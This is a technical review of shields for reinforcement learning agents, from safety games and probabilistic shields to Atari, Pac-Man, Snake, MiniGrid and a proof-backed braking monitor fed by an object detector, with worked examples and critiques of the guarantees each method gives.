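# Shielding reinforcement learning agents in Atari and other image-based environments

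## What a shield proves and what it needs to know

A shield keeps a reinforcement learning agent out of forbidden states, both during training and afterwards, by blocking or replacing an action when a model of the environment shows that it could lead to such a state. The first shields for learning agents came with proofs of correctness for small environments whose states and rules the designers had specified exactly. In a video game or with a camera, the agent receives an image, and a proof applies only once the state of the environment has been worked out from that image.

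Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward in the long run. This is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action.

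An agent that learns by trial and error must have an accident before it can learn from the penalty, so penalizing accidents does not help much. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) add in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent acting on the best of what it has learned is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

### Stating what must never happen

Bloem and colleagues proposed in 2015 to attach a corrective component to a running system. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, revised for AAAI 2018). They specify forbidden behaviour in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level > 0) requires that a water tank never runs dry.

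A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because the drone could still arrive after any finite period of wandering.

The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The water level must stay between its limits, and the inflow valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. The current level is enough to check the first rule, but whether the controller may close the valve depends on when it opened it. A small automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run step by step, records this history. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides by Alechina and Logan, gives the worst-case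 size of such an automaton as double exponential in the length of the formula that states the rule. A rule that only forbids entering a certain kind of state needs one state plus an error state.

### Filtering before the choice, correcting after it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield sits between the agent and the environment, passing safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones. A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept the list as extra input. Several common algorithms have versions that do.

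Correction works with any agent, including one that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But when the agent chooses "right" and the shield executes "left", the learner needs a rule for what reward to assign to "right". Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either recording a punishment for "right" or crediting it with whatever reward "left" earned. Under either rule, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Their 2018 version presents only the correcting kind of shield.

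### Building the shield by solving a game

The construction takes two inputs: the safety property, written as an automaton, and an abstraction, which is a smaller description of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. For the tank, the abstraction tracks the water level in one-litre steps and the range of inflow and outflow. It ignores the energy bill, which the agent is there to learn about. The abstraction has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, though it may also allow behaviour that never occurs there.

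Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata into a two-player safety game. Each game state pairs a state of the property automaton with a state of the abstraction automaton. In each round, the environment player chooses an observation and the system player chooses an action, which together determine the next game state. The system player wins if play never leaves the safe states. Treating the environment as an opponent is a way to cover everything it might do without knowing any probabilities.

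The winning region is the set of states from which the system player can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. Alechina and Logan give the calculation in its plainest form:

- W₀ is the set of all safe states.
- Wᵢ₊₁ keeps those states of Wᵢ that have at least one action whose every possible successor lies in Wᵢ.
- Stop when a round removes nothing.

The set is finite and only shrinks, so the procedure always ends, in time that grows linearly with the size of the game. If no states remain, no shield exists for that property and that model. Otherwise, one more pass finds the actions in each remaining state that are certain to stay inside the set, and the shield allows exactly those actions.

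An invented corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, illustrates the procedure. The agent can go left or right. Cell 5 is acid. Cells 3 and 4 are a conveyor belt that moves the agent one cell to the right, whatever it chooses.

| Round | Cells left in the set | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Cell 5, which is acid |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Cell 4: the belt leads into 5 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | Cell 3: the belt leads into 4 |
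| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Nothing: from 2 the agent can go left |

The winning region is cells 0 to 2, so the shield blocks "right" in cell 2 and does not restrict the agent anywhere else. Cells 3 and 4 contain nothing harmful, so a check for acid in only the next cell would let the agent step onto the belt.

Many later shields examine a fixed number of future steps, the look-ahead horizon H, instead of computing the winning region. If H is too small, the shield can detect danger too late, as the corridor shows. From cell 2, a two-step look-ahead that starts with "right" reaches cells 3 and 4 and finds no acid. A three-step look-ahead reaches the acid in cell 5. The two-step shield detects the acid only once the agent is on the belt, when every action ends in it. A belt of n cells needs a horizon of n + 1, and nothing in the two-step search indicates that its horizon is too short.

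The same effect occurs in the water tank, where the shield prevents the valve from being opened above a level of 93 litres, although 94 litres is a safe amount of water. This is because the valve must stay open for three seconds, up to 2 litres may flow in each second, and there may be no outflow. The game for this example has 602 states, and the synthesis took less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible given the abstraction. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a later violation that nothing could prevent. A coarser abstraction is consistent with more environments, so its shield blocks more actions.

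### The guarantee and its three premises

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the property can fail only after the environment has done something that the abstraction ruled out. So if the labels are correct, the model covers the real dynamics, and the shield has the true current state, an agent that starts in the winning region never violates the property, in training or in use, whatever it tries. This guarantee covers all future time and does not depend on how well the agent has learned.

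Each premise can fail on its own in the corridor.

A shield needs a correct labelling function, the rule that marks each state as safe or unsafe. If the function wrongly marks cell 5 as safe, the iteration removes nothing and the shield never intervenes.

A shield needs a model that covers the real dynamics. Suppose the designer mistook the belt for ordinary floor. The winning region then runs from cell 0 to cell 4, and the shield blocks only "right" in cell 4. The shield lets the agent step onto the belt, and the agent arrives in cell 4, goes left as the shield requires, and ends up in the acid.

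A shield needs the correct current state. If a sensor reports cell 1 while the agent is in cell 2, the shield allows "right", which is safe in cell 1 but not in cell 2.

The proof is intact in all three cases. It just does not apply.

The game used to construct the shield counts a state as won for the system player whenever the environment has departed from the abstraction, because the shield only has to behave correctly in environments that match its model. After a mismatch, every action therefore counts as winning and the shield stops blocking, even though the mismatch is evidence that something is wrong. Alechina and Logan call this a debatable choice. A designer could add a fallback for such cases, such as braking or landing, and Koenighofer and colleagues recommend one for any shield that ends up outside the winning region.

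The same review, which appeared in print in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025, acknowledges that although a shield keeps the agent out of every state marked "collision", it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### Atari as a test bed

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into a standard test for learning agents. The software wraps an emulator of the console, which has 128 bytes of RAM and a 160-by-210-pixel screen. The joystick and its single button give up to 18 actions. Games run at 60 frames a second, and the emulator can run up to a hundred times faster. It can also save and restore its state, so a program can try an action, see the result and go back.

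This machine is tiny by software standards but still far too big for the iteration above. Its 128 bytes of memory can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different states, or about 10³⁰⁸ (calculated from the memory size, not taken from the paper). A complete forward search is no easier. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that looking one second ahead over all 18 actions takes about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps. With a budget of 100,000 steps per frame, their exhaustive search reached about a third of a second ahead, which was often enough to avoid immediate death in a game but little else. An Atari shield therefore needs either a much smaller abstraction or a short horizon.

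Sources differ a little on what the complete state is. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) counts the memory plus a set of registers and timers. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues hold that the memory and the joystick input are enough to infer the next state. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) accepts this for the joystick but adds the position of the dial for games that use a paddle controller, because the controller keeps that position outside the console's memory. The difference matters for a proof, though hardly for training an agent, because identical memories can have different futures if the paddle positions differ.

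The games are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can exploit this by memorising a good sequence of moves without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues built an algorithm, the Brute, that does roughly this, and it averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known neural network agent. They then introduced sticky actions, which give the emulator a 0.25 probability at every frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the last one it executed. With sticky actions, the Brute averaged 308 points and DQN averaged 3,123. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 is the highest probability at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls.

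Frame skipping is the other complication. To save computing time, the agent usually chooses an action only every fourth frame, and the software repeats that action in between. It follows from the rules for frame skipping and sticky actions that the old action may persist for zero to four frames, so a single decision has five possible outcomes even though the game itself is deterministic. These settings vary by version, and a violation count measured under one setting does not apply to another. Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current documentation, lists a frame skip of 4 and 25% stickiness for the recommended "v5" games, and neither for the older "NoFrameskip-v4" games that many researchers still use.

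Sticky actions can make an absolute guarantee very restrictive. In the corridor, with one draw per step, an agent that has just moved right from cell 0 to cell 1 may be carried right twice more, onto the belt, even if it chooses only "left" from then on. The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The safety game counts every possible successor, however unlikely, so the state "in cell 1, having just moved right" drops out of the winning region, and the shield has to block "right" in every cell, including cell 0.

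A probabilistic shield is the usual way out. Koenighofer and colleagues describe one that allows an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of a violation within H steps stays at or below a threshold. Call that allowed violation probability Δ. With Δ = 0.1 and H = 5, the sticky corridor reopens a little: "right" from cell 0 carries a risk of 3/64, about 4.7%, and passes, while "right" from cell 1 carries at least 18.75% and does not. What this establishes is that a sufficiently safe path exists after each single decision. It does not bound the risk of the agent's policy as a whole, as Koenighofer and colleagues concede, because the shield grants the same allowance again at every step. An agent that tries "right" from cell 0 ten times, retreating after each attempt, ends in the acid with a probability of about 38%. (All figures for the corridor are calculations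 from its invented rules.)

### Why one frame is not a state

So far we have assumed that the shield can read the state, but a single Atari frame doesn't show all of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in Pong or Breakout, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A ball heading for the paddle can look the same as one leaving it. Many games also draw some objects only on alternating frames, because the slow glow of old television tubes hid the gaps. An object can therefore be in the game but missing from the frame.

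*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that, by default, the agent receives a stack of the last four processed images, which reveals motion. Each image takes the brighter value of each pixel over two neighbouring frames, which restores flickering objects. This is mostly enough for playing well. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) could not identify any game, among those it considered, that remained partially observable given the last four frames.

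A proof requires more than that. Four images at a frame skip of four span roughly a quarter of a second, so they can't reveal a hidden timer that has left no trace on the screen for longer than that. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that in a deterministic game, the entire history of play determines the next screen. With sticky actions, even the full history is not enough, because it records the actions the agent chose, which may differ from those the emulator executed.

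For a shield that has only the screen, the premise about the current state fails outright. The premise about labels also fails, because the labelling function applies to states. Whether the submarine still has oxygen, for example, is a fact about the game's memory that now has to be recovered from pixels. As for the model premise, the rules of the game have not changed, but rules written over single frames cannot replace them, because the same frame can have different successors depending on information not visible in it. A designer has to supply a description of objects and their movements, or train a network to produce one, and either can be wrong.

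A shield can handle missing information cautiously by permitting only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the image. If cells 1 and 2 look the same in the image, a shield without memory blocks "right" in both. The agent stays safe but can no longer use cell 2. Koenighofer and colleagues report that such conservative shields exist for non-trivial examples, although computing policies under partial observation is hard in general and undecidable for some problems.

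In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield required the submarine to surface in time and forbade it to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The agent received only colour images, but the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, so it did not have to infer them from images. They report that the shielded agent never violated either requirement and scored as well as the unshielded one, but they give no violation count for the unshielded agent. The experiment shows that a shield with perfect information can protect an agent that works from pixels, but it did not test a shield that also has to work from pixels. The 2018 version of the paper replaces Seaquest with a small Pac-Man-like grid.

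## Pac-Man and Snake with shields built from the rules of the game

The Seaquest shield only had to check a few numbers in the simulator's memory. Pac-Man is harder to shield because ghosts chase the player through a maze, and whether a corridor is safe depends on where the ghosts will be several steps later. The experiments on Pac-Man and Snake still give the shield exact positions from the game's internal state, so they test its look-ahead but not how to get those positions from the screen.

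Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier shielded a robot in a small grid game. In the 2017 version of their paper, which does not include Pac-Man, the robot must visit two coloured regions of a 15-by-9 grid in order while an opponent circles the centre. Synthesizing the shield from an exact model of the grid took 0.6 seconds. In this grid and a 9-by-9 one with bombs, only unshielded robots had episodes with negative reward.

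A ghost is harder to predict than an opponent that follows a fixed route, and a shield that guards against every move a ghost could make may leave the player with no permitted actions.

### Estimating how the ghosts move

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the worst-case ghost with a statistical one. They observed each ghost in small mazes and counted its moves. For Pac-Man's position they recorded only a rough zone as seen from the ghost, such as near or far, north or south. The estimated probability that a ghost in cell v moves to the neighbouring cell v′ while Pac-Man is in zone c is the relative frequency:

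B(v → v′ | c) = h(v → v′, c) / Σ_w h(v → w, c)

Here h is the number of times the ghost made that move with Pac-Man in that zone, and the sum runs over all neighbouring cells w. For example, if a ghost had gone north in 70 of 100 such cases, the model would give "north" a probability of 0.7. Because the zones are relative to the ghost, counts from small mazes can be reused in large ones.

This formula gives zero probability to any move that never occurred in the observations, so the shield treats that move as impossible. Jansen and colleagues mention a softmax as an alternative, which would give every move a nonzero probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), which includes a Pac-Man task played from images, cautiously assumes that a ghost can move to any neighbouring cell.

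### From 10⁵⁰ states to a million

The full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. Most of that comes from the dots, since each dot can be present or eaten and so doubles the count. Dots matter for the score but can't hurt Pac-Man. The shield's model drops them and keeps only the position of every figure and whose turn it is, which leaves about 10¹² states. (For comparison, five figures in a maze of 250 cells can stand in 250⁵ ≈ 10¹² ways; this is a calculation with an invented maze.)

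That is still too many, so Jansen and colleagues look only 10 steps ahead. A short horizon also makes it possible to tell better actions from worse ones, because over unlimited time the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man is often 1 whatever he does. And since the ghost model is only an estimate, looking fewer steps ahead limits how much its errors add up.

With H = 10, the calculation can treat each decision separately and include only the positions within reach. The model leaves out any ghost that can't reach Pac-Man in ten steps. The shield calculates the risk from each remaining ghost separately, then combines the results. If two ghosts catch Pac-Man independently with probabilities p and q, the combined risk is p + q − pq. Each individual model has about a million states, which Storm, a program that calculates such probabilities from a model, can handle.

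Calculating the risk from each ghost separately can underestimate the total risk. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that Pac-Man is in a long corridor with no side exits and a ghost is closing in from each end. He could escape the left ghost alone by running right and the right ghost alone by running left, so both risks are zero and so is their combination, even though he can't escape both ghosts. The risks are independent for a fixed route, but the separate calculations may assume different routes.

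### Comparing an action with the safest one

For each action a, the shield calculates val(a), the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within the horizon if he plays as safely as possible after a. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ val(safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything passes. The risks sit in a table, so a designer can change δ during play without recalculating anything. The introduction of the paper describes δ as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk, which sounds like a difference, but the formal definition is this ratio.

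A relative rule compares each action with the safest one available, so it always allows at least that action, even when every move is dangerous and a fixed limit would block them all.

But the rule allows more risk as the agent's situation becomes more dangerous. With δ = 0.5, if the safest action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any. If the safest action carries a 10% risk, the shield allows actions with up to 20% risk, and if the safest action carries a 50% risk, it blocks nothing. These figures follow from the rule's definition. Jansen and colleagues also weaken the shield when the agent stops making progress. They lower δ slightly until the score improves, then restore it. They used this option in their experiments but do not report the value of δ.

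### What the Pac-Man shield achieved

The learning agent received only three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. It did not receive the screen image or the full state. It gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being captured. The table gives averages over the 300 training games in each maze.

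| Maze | Ghosts | Separate calculations | Time on one core | Score without shield | Score with shield | Won without | Won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 min | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 min | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 61 min | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 h | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The paper reports wins, not violations, but every game ends with either a cleared maze or a capture, so each lost game contains exactly one violation. In the smallest maze, ghosts caught Pac-Man in about 48 of 300 games with the shield and 288 without it (calculated from the win rates). In the largest maze, a ghost caught him in practically every game, with or without the shield. The shield only delayed capture there long enough to raise the score.

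Jansen and colleagues attribute the failures with three and four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to foresee an encirclement. The ghost-by-ghost calculation could also contribute, because it gets encirclements wrong. The comparison also favors the shield somewhat, because an agent that loses 96% of its games against a single ghost has a lot of room to improve. A better player would probably have needed less help.

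In a second test, with fork-lifts in a warehouse, Jansen and colleagues varied how many crossings they shielded. Runs succeeded 16% of the time with no shield, 31% with the two crossings nearest the exit shielded, and 71% with eight shielded. Shielding more than eight made little difference. So a shield doesn't have to cover the whole map if the designer knows where the danger is concentrated.

### Calculating risks on the move

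Each maze needs its own risk table. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead calculate the risks during the game, an idea that already appears in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020). They use a two-player version of Snake in which the first snake to eat all the apples of its own colour wins, and a snake that hits the other or itself loses.

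A snake in a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the next crossing, so the program analyzes that crossing in advance. When the snake enters the corridor, the program builds a model of the crossing and the H steps after it, including every move the opponent may make in the meantime and its probability. It then computes the lowest achievable collision risk for each exit. When the snake reaches the crossing, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

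The calculation starts before the agent arrives, so it averages over the positions the opponent might occupy by then. In a hypothetical example, an exit is fatal only if the opponent is in one particular position, which has a probability of 10%. The wait-time calculation gives that exit a 10% risk, even if the opponent has since moved to that position. The program therefore recalculates whenever the opponent commits to a corridor, and can reuse most of the earlier work.

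Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 calculations per setting, with snakes of length 10 and 15. Up to H = 17, every calculation took less than a second. At H = 20, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three. Near H = 30, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. The length of the snake hardly affected these times.

No state counts are given, only an upper bound that grows like H · ℓᵃ · ℓᵉ, where ℓ is the length of the snakes, and a and e are the numbers of crossings that the agent and its opponent can reach within the horizon H. Calculated from this formula without constant factors, the bound for H = 15 and ℓ = 15 is about 760,000 with two crossings each and about 171 million with three each.

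The calculation is not guaranteed to finish before the snake reaches the crossing, so the method suits tasks in which the agent can wait. It also needs corridors, where the agent has no decision to make, and Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably fail if every state required a decision. Every state does require one in Atari, where an agent with a frame skip of four decides 15 times a second, leaving the shield about 67 milliseconds for each decision.

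In the first experiment, a simple learner with a 15-step shield never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while a learner trained without a shield won 54.

The second set of experiments used a neural network. The program built the network's image-like input from the game state, not the screen, with four layers for the map, the two snakes and the apples. Here Könighofer and colleagues used a fixed limit instead of the relative one: the shield blocked an exit if its risk exceeded Δ = 0.01 or, in a looser version, 0.5 (the source writes λ). If no exit met the limit, the shield allowed the safest one. Some agents also received a 100-point penalty for each blocked action, so that they could learn what was dangerous.

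One of these agents had a reward that encouraged it to cut the other snake off. The table gives its wins in 1,000 games.

| Training | Wins, shield removed | Wins with shield, Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, Δ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, Δ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, Δ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

The agents trained with a shield played worst once it was removed, because they had experienced few collisions to learn from. The penalties helped only partly. The paper suggests this may be because they apply to moves that might lead to a collision later rather than to the collision itself.

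With the Δ = 0.01 shield, none of the 1,000 games ended in a collision. The threshold permits a 1% risk at every crossing, which would have allowed many collisions. The true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per game at 95% confidence (calculated here).

### What a relative threshold guarantees

Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield never raises the lowest achievable risk in any state, because it always leaves the safest action available. This also means the agent always has at least one move. But the agent doesn't have to follow the safest path, and they acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still lead to a violation with high probability. In the abstract, they write more boldly of decisions that "adhere to safety constraints with high probability".

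In an example with invented risks, an agent passes ten junctions in a row. At each, the safest exit carries a 10% risk of capture and the other exit 20%, and the shield's horizon covers one junction at a time. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both exits at every junction, and an agent that always takes the riskier one has an 89% chance of being caught. With δ = 1, the strictest setting, the shield allows only the safest exit, but the chance is still 65% because that exit is itself dangerous. Since δ limits risk only relative to the safest action, it can't be added up over the steps of a game to bound the total risk, as a fixed limit can if some action always meets it.

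Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) state in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that relative shields and their variants "do not guarantee any safety". They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can keep the overall risk below a limit and still allow every policy that meets that limit.

The proof uses a fair coin toss and a 50% limit on the probability of death. After either result, the agent can choose a safe or a fatal action. A policy that picks the fatal action only after heads stays within the limit, and so does one that picks it only after tails. A shield that allows both policies must allow the fatal action after either result, so it also allows an agent to die with certainty. This happens because the shield has information about the actual result of the toss, but not about what the agent would have done after the other result.

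Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless prove that their shield allows exactly the safe policies. The two results are consistent because their agent must both pick an action and divide a budget of permitted risk among the possible next states. If the next state depends on a coin toss, for example, the agent must decide before the toss whether to take its risk after heads or after tails.

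Their paper is also relevant to the ghosts. Their experiments show that a shield can violate its own limit if it treats a probability estimated from counts as exact, because the estimate has a statistical error. They instead use a range of probabilities that contains the true one with high confidence, and plan for the worst value in that range. Jansen and colleagues mention a standard bound on how many observations a good estimate needs, but they compute the risks in their table from single estimates.

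### Models generated from the environment

Shielding still requires someone to write a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) automates this step for MiniGrid, a popular set of small grid worlds. Its extension, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery tiles, sticky actions and opponents, and translates each environment into a formal model, from which a Python library calculates the shield.

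In the slippery cliff task, the agent must reach a goal without sliding into lava. On the slippery tiles, it slips north or south with a probability of 0.1, depending on the tilt. The shield blocks an action if the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava afterwards, with no time limit, exceeds a fixed limit Δ of either 0.01 or 0.001. This keeps the agent at a distance from the lava. As a rough guide to that distance, two slips in a row have a probability of 0.01 and three have a probability of 0.001, if any steering in between is ignored.

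A violation in this task is a slide into lava. Averaged over five training runs, the agent earned a high reward early with either shield and with "only a small number of safety violations", according to Pranger and Könighofer, who plot the number but don't state it in the text. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal, but it kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

Some violations remain, as expected, because this limit also applies to each decision separately. If no action meets the limit, the shield falls back on the least risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer's claim that the shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold" therefore holds only for single decisions in states where at least one action meets the limit.

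In the second task, an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shield treats the opponent as a worst-case adversary, as in the safety game, and sets Δ = 0. Because no risk is allowed at any step, risk doesn't accumulate, and the guarantee covers the whole run if the agent starts in the winning region. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

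In both tasks, the shield works on the exact state, and the program generates the model from the environment, so the model is guaranteed to match it. The agent receives the shield's list of allowed actions along with its observation, whose format the paper doesn't specify. The tool lists every state individually in its calculations, which limits it to small worlds. Outside MiniGridSafe, users have to supply both the model and a function that translates each observation into a state of that model. This function takes a few lines of code if the observation already contains the coordinates, but if the observation is a camera image, the function has to find the objects first.

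## An object detector in front of a proved safety monitor

The shields for Pac-Man, Snake and MiniGridSafe all received exact positions from the program that ran the game. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) described a method that works without that access, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL). VSRL uses a neural network to find objects in the image, then checks each action against a formula derived from a computer-checked proof. The proof covers the formula but not the network, so the guarantee depends on how far the detected positions can be from the true ones. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) revised the paper for a conference under the same title, changing one set of results and treating the assumptions much more cautiously.

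### Template matching in Road Runner

The group had started with an Atari game. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) describes a forerunner called FOSSIL, which the group presented at a workshop in 2019. FOSSIL locates objects by template matching, comparing a stored picture of each object with every part of the screen.

In Road Runner, the player collects bird seed while avoiding a car and a coyote. The shield needs no template for the seed, because seed affects only the score. The agent's network still receives the whole image, so it can learn from the rewards that seed is worth collecting. This arrangement in VSRL saves a lot of work because a designer has to describe only the dangers.

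Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL does not explain how to make the template matching robust, and their text gives no violation count for Road Runner. They also report that penalizing the agent for actions the shield rejected lowered its performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states, although similar penalties had helped a little in the Snake experiments.

### Training a detector from one picture per object

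VSRL replaces the templates with a trained detector. The designer supplies one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. For every training batch, a program generates new images by pasting the objects onto the background at random positions, with random flips and rotations. The known positions serve as labels, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The agent also doesn't have to act in the environment, and risk accidents there, to produce the training data.

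The detector is a small variant of CenterNet, a network that finds objects by their center points. For speed, Hunt and colleagues keep only the first block of ResNet-18, a standard image network. The detector takes a grayscale image and divides it into cells of 4 by 4 pixels. For each cell and object type, it outputs the probability that an object of that type is centered there. The program records an object wherever this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighboring cell has a higher one. Two further outputs correct for the coarseness of the grid. The result is a list of object types and center positions. It leaves out sizes because the objects in these environments never change size.

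A single image doesn't show movement, so in the 2021 version Hunt and colleagues assume separate sensors for the agent's own speed and heading in every environment except a simple grid world. These sensors don't measure how fast anything else is moving.

### Deriving the check from a proof

Computing a winning region round by round requires a finite set of states, but positions and speeds are real numbers. A theorem prover can handle these by reasoning about formulas that each describe infinitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) had already used such proofs to limit what a learning agent may try in a simple model of adaptive cruise control. VSRL uses the same technique and the same theorem prover, KeYmaera X.

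The designer writes four things: a condition on the starting state (init), a description of which actions the controller may choose (ctrl), equations for how the world then moves (plant), and the safety property (safe). KeYmaera X has to prove

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

The star means "repeated any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, it stays safe however many times the controller acts and the environment changes.

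The proof uses an invariant, a condition J that holds in every permitted starting state, implies safety, and remains true after each round of ctrl and plant. The states that satisfy J serve as the winning region, although J need not describe the largest such set. There is no look-ahead horizon, so the guarantee covers all future time.

Finding such a proof is hard. No algorithm can do it for every system of this kind, and Hunt and colleagues reuse models of cruise control and ground robots that other researchers had already verified. But once the proof exists, the resulting check takes little computation. The program inserts the current numbers into a plain formula whose length grows in proportion to the number of object types.

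The proof does not quite cover the running program. According to the documentation of the released code, IBM's *vsrl framework*, developers often have to translate the constraints into Python by hand. A mistake in that translation would make the shield wrong even though the proof is correct.

### The braking rule

A car has to begin braking early enough, much as the agent in the corridor had to turn back before the conveyor belt.

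Suppose an agent drives straight at an obstacle with speed v, and the gap between them is d. The agent can brake with a deceleration of at most B, and it chooses a new acceleration every T seconds. If it chooses a, it covers a distance of vT + aT²/2 before its next decision and is then moving at v + aT. From that speed, it needs a further (v + aT)²/2B to stop. The gap must be larger than the two distances together. Multiplying by 2B, and subtracting a margin ε from the gap for detection error, gives the rule for allowing a:

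2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

(Hunt and colleagues print this rule in coordinates whose signs do not fit together, so that driving forward would increase the distance to the obstacle. Fulton and colleagues use the gap, with consistent signs, in a similar example about a car and a stop sign.)

If v = 4, B = 2, T = 0.5 and a = 1, in meters and seconds, the right-hand side is 28.75, so d − ε must be above 7.19. This matches the direct calculation, in which the agent covers 2.125 meters while accelerating and another 5.06 while braking.

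Suppose the detector returns a gap of 8 meters, with ε = 0.5. Since 7.5 is more than 7.19, the shield allows the acceleration. If the detector's error is within the bound, the true gap is at least 7.5 meters, and the agent can still stop with at least 31 centimeters to spare. But if the detector is off by 1 meter and the true gap is 7 meters, the agent hits the obstacle at about 0.87 meters per second, even if it brakes fully from the next decision on. The shield allows the acceleration in both cases because it evaluates the same correct formula on the same reading.

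This calculation treats the agent's own position as exact. If both positions come from the detector and each can be off by ε, the gap can be off by 2ε, so the rule has to subtract 2ε. With ε = 0.5, that leaves 7 meters and the shield rejects the acceleration. The paper's example limits the perception error to ε/2, presumably for this reason.

### Four assumptions and a theorem about detected positions

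VSRL rests on four assumptions:

1. The detected position of every object lies within a distance ε of its true position.
2. The starting states are safe, and every state that the agent reaches through safe actions offers at least one more safe action.
3. The model of the environment includes everything that can really happen. It may include more.
4. The model of the controller likewise includes everything that the agent's actions can do.

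Assumptions 3 and 4 correspond to the conservative abstraction of the earlier shields. The detector ψ maps the image sᵢ at step i to a list of detected positions, ψ(sᵢ). Hunt and colleagues prove that if all four assumptions hold along a run and the shield filters every action, then safe(ψ(sᵢ)) is true at every step. Read literally, the theorem guarantees that the detected positions never show the agent colliding with anything.

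A margin in the safety property carries this over to the real objects. Hunt and colleagues, in their diagram of the method, require the distance between robot and hazard to exceed ε, not zero. If the detected distance is more than ε and is off by at most ε, the true distance is more than zero. (As in the braking example, the margin has to be 2ε if both positions can be off by ε.) The bound on the detector's error is needed only for this last step, and the printed proof never uses it.

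That proof does place a different demand on the detector. As the paper states it, assumption 3 requires the model to allow a transition from each detector output to the next. Suppose an agent is standing still 5 meters from a fixed obstacle, with ε = 0.5, and the detector puts the gap at 5.0 meters in one image and 4.8 in the next. Both readings are well within the bound and the physics is right, but no sensible model allows a gap to shrink while nothing moves, so the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

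For the braking rule, reasoning about the true gap instead fixes this (the argument and its numbers are this report's, not the paper's). The true gap is never smaller than d − ε, so any action that passes the rule with d − ε would also pass with the true gap. True gaps don't jitter, so the model fits them, and an agent that can stop now will still be able to stop at its next decision.

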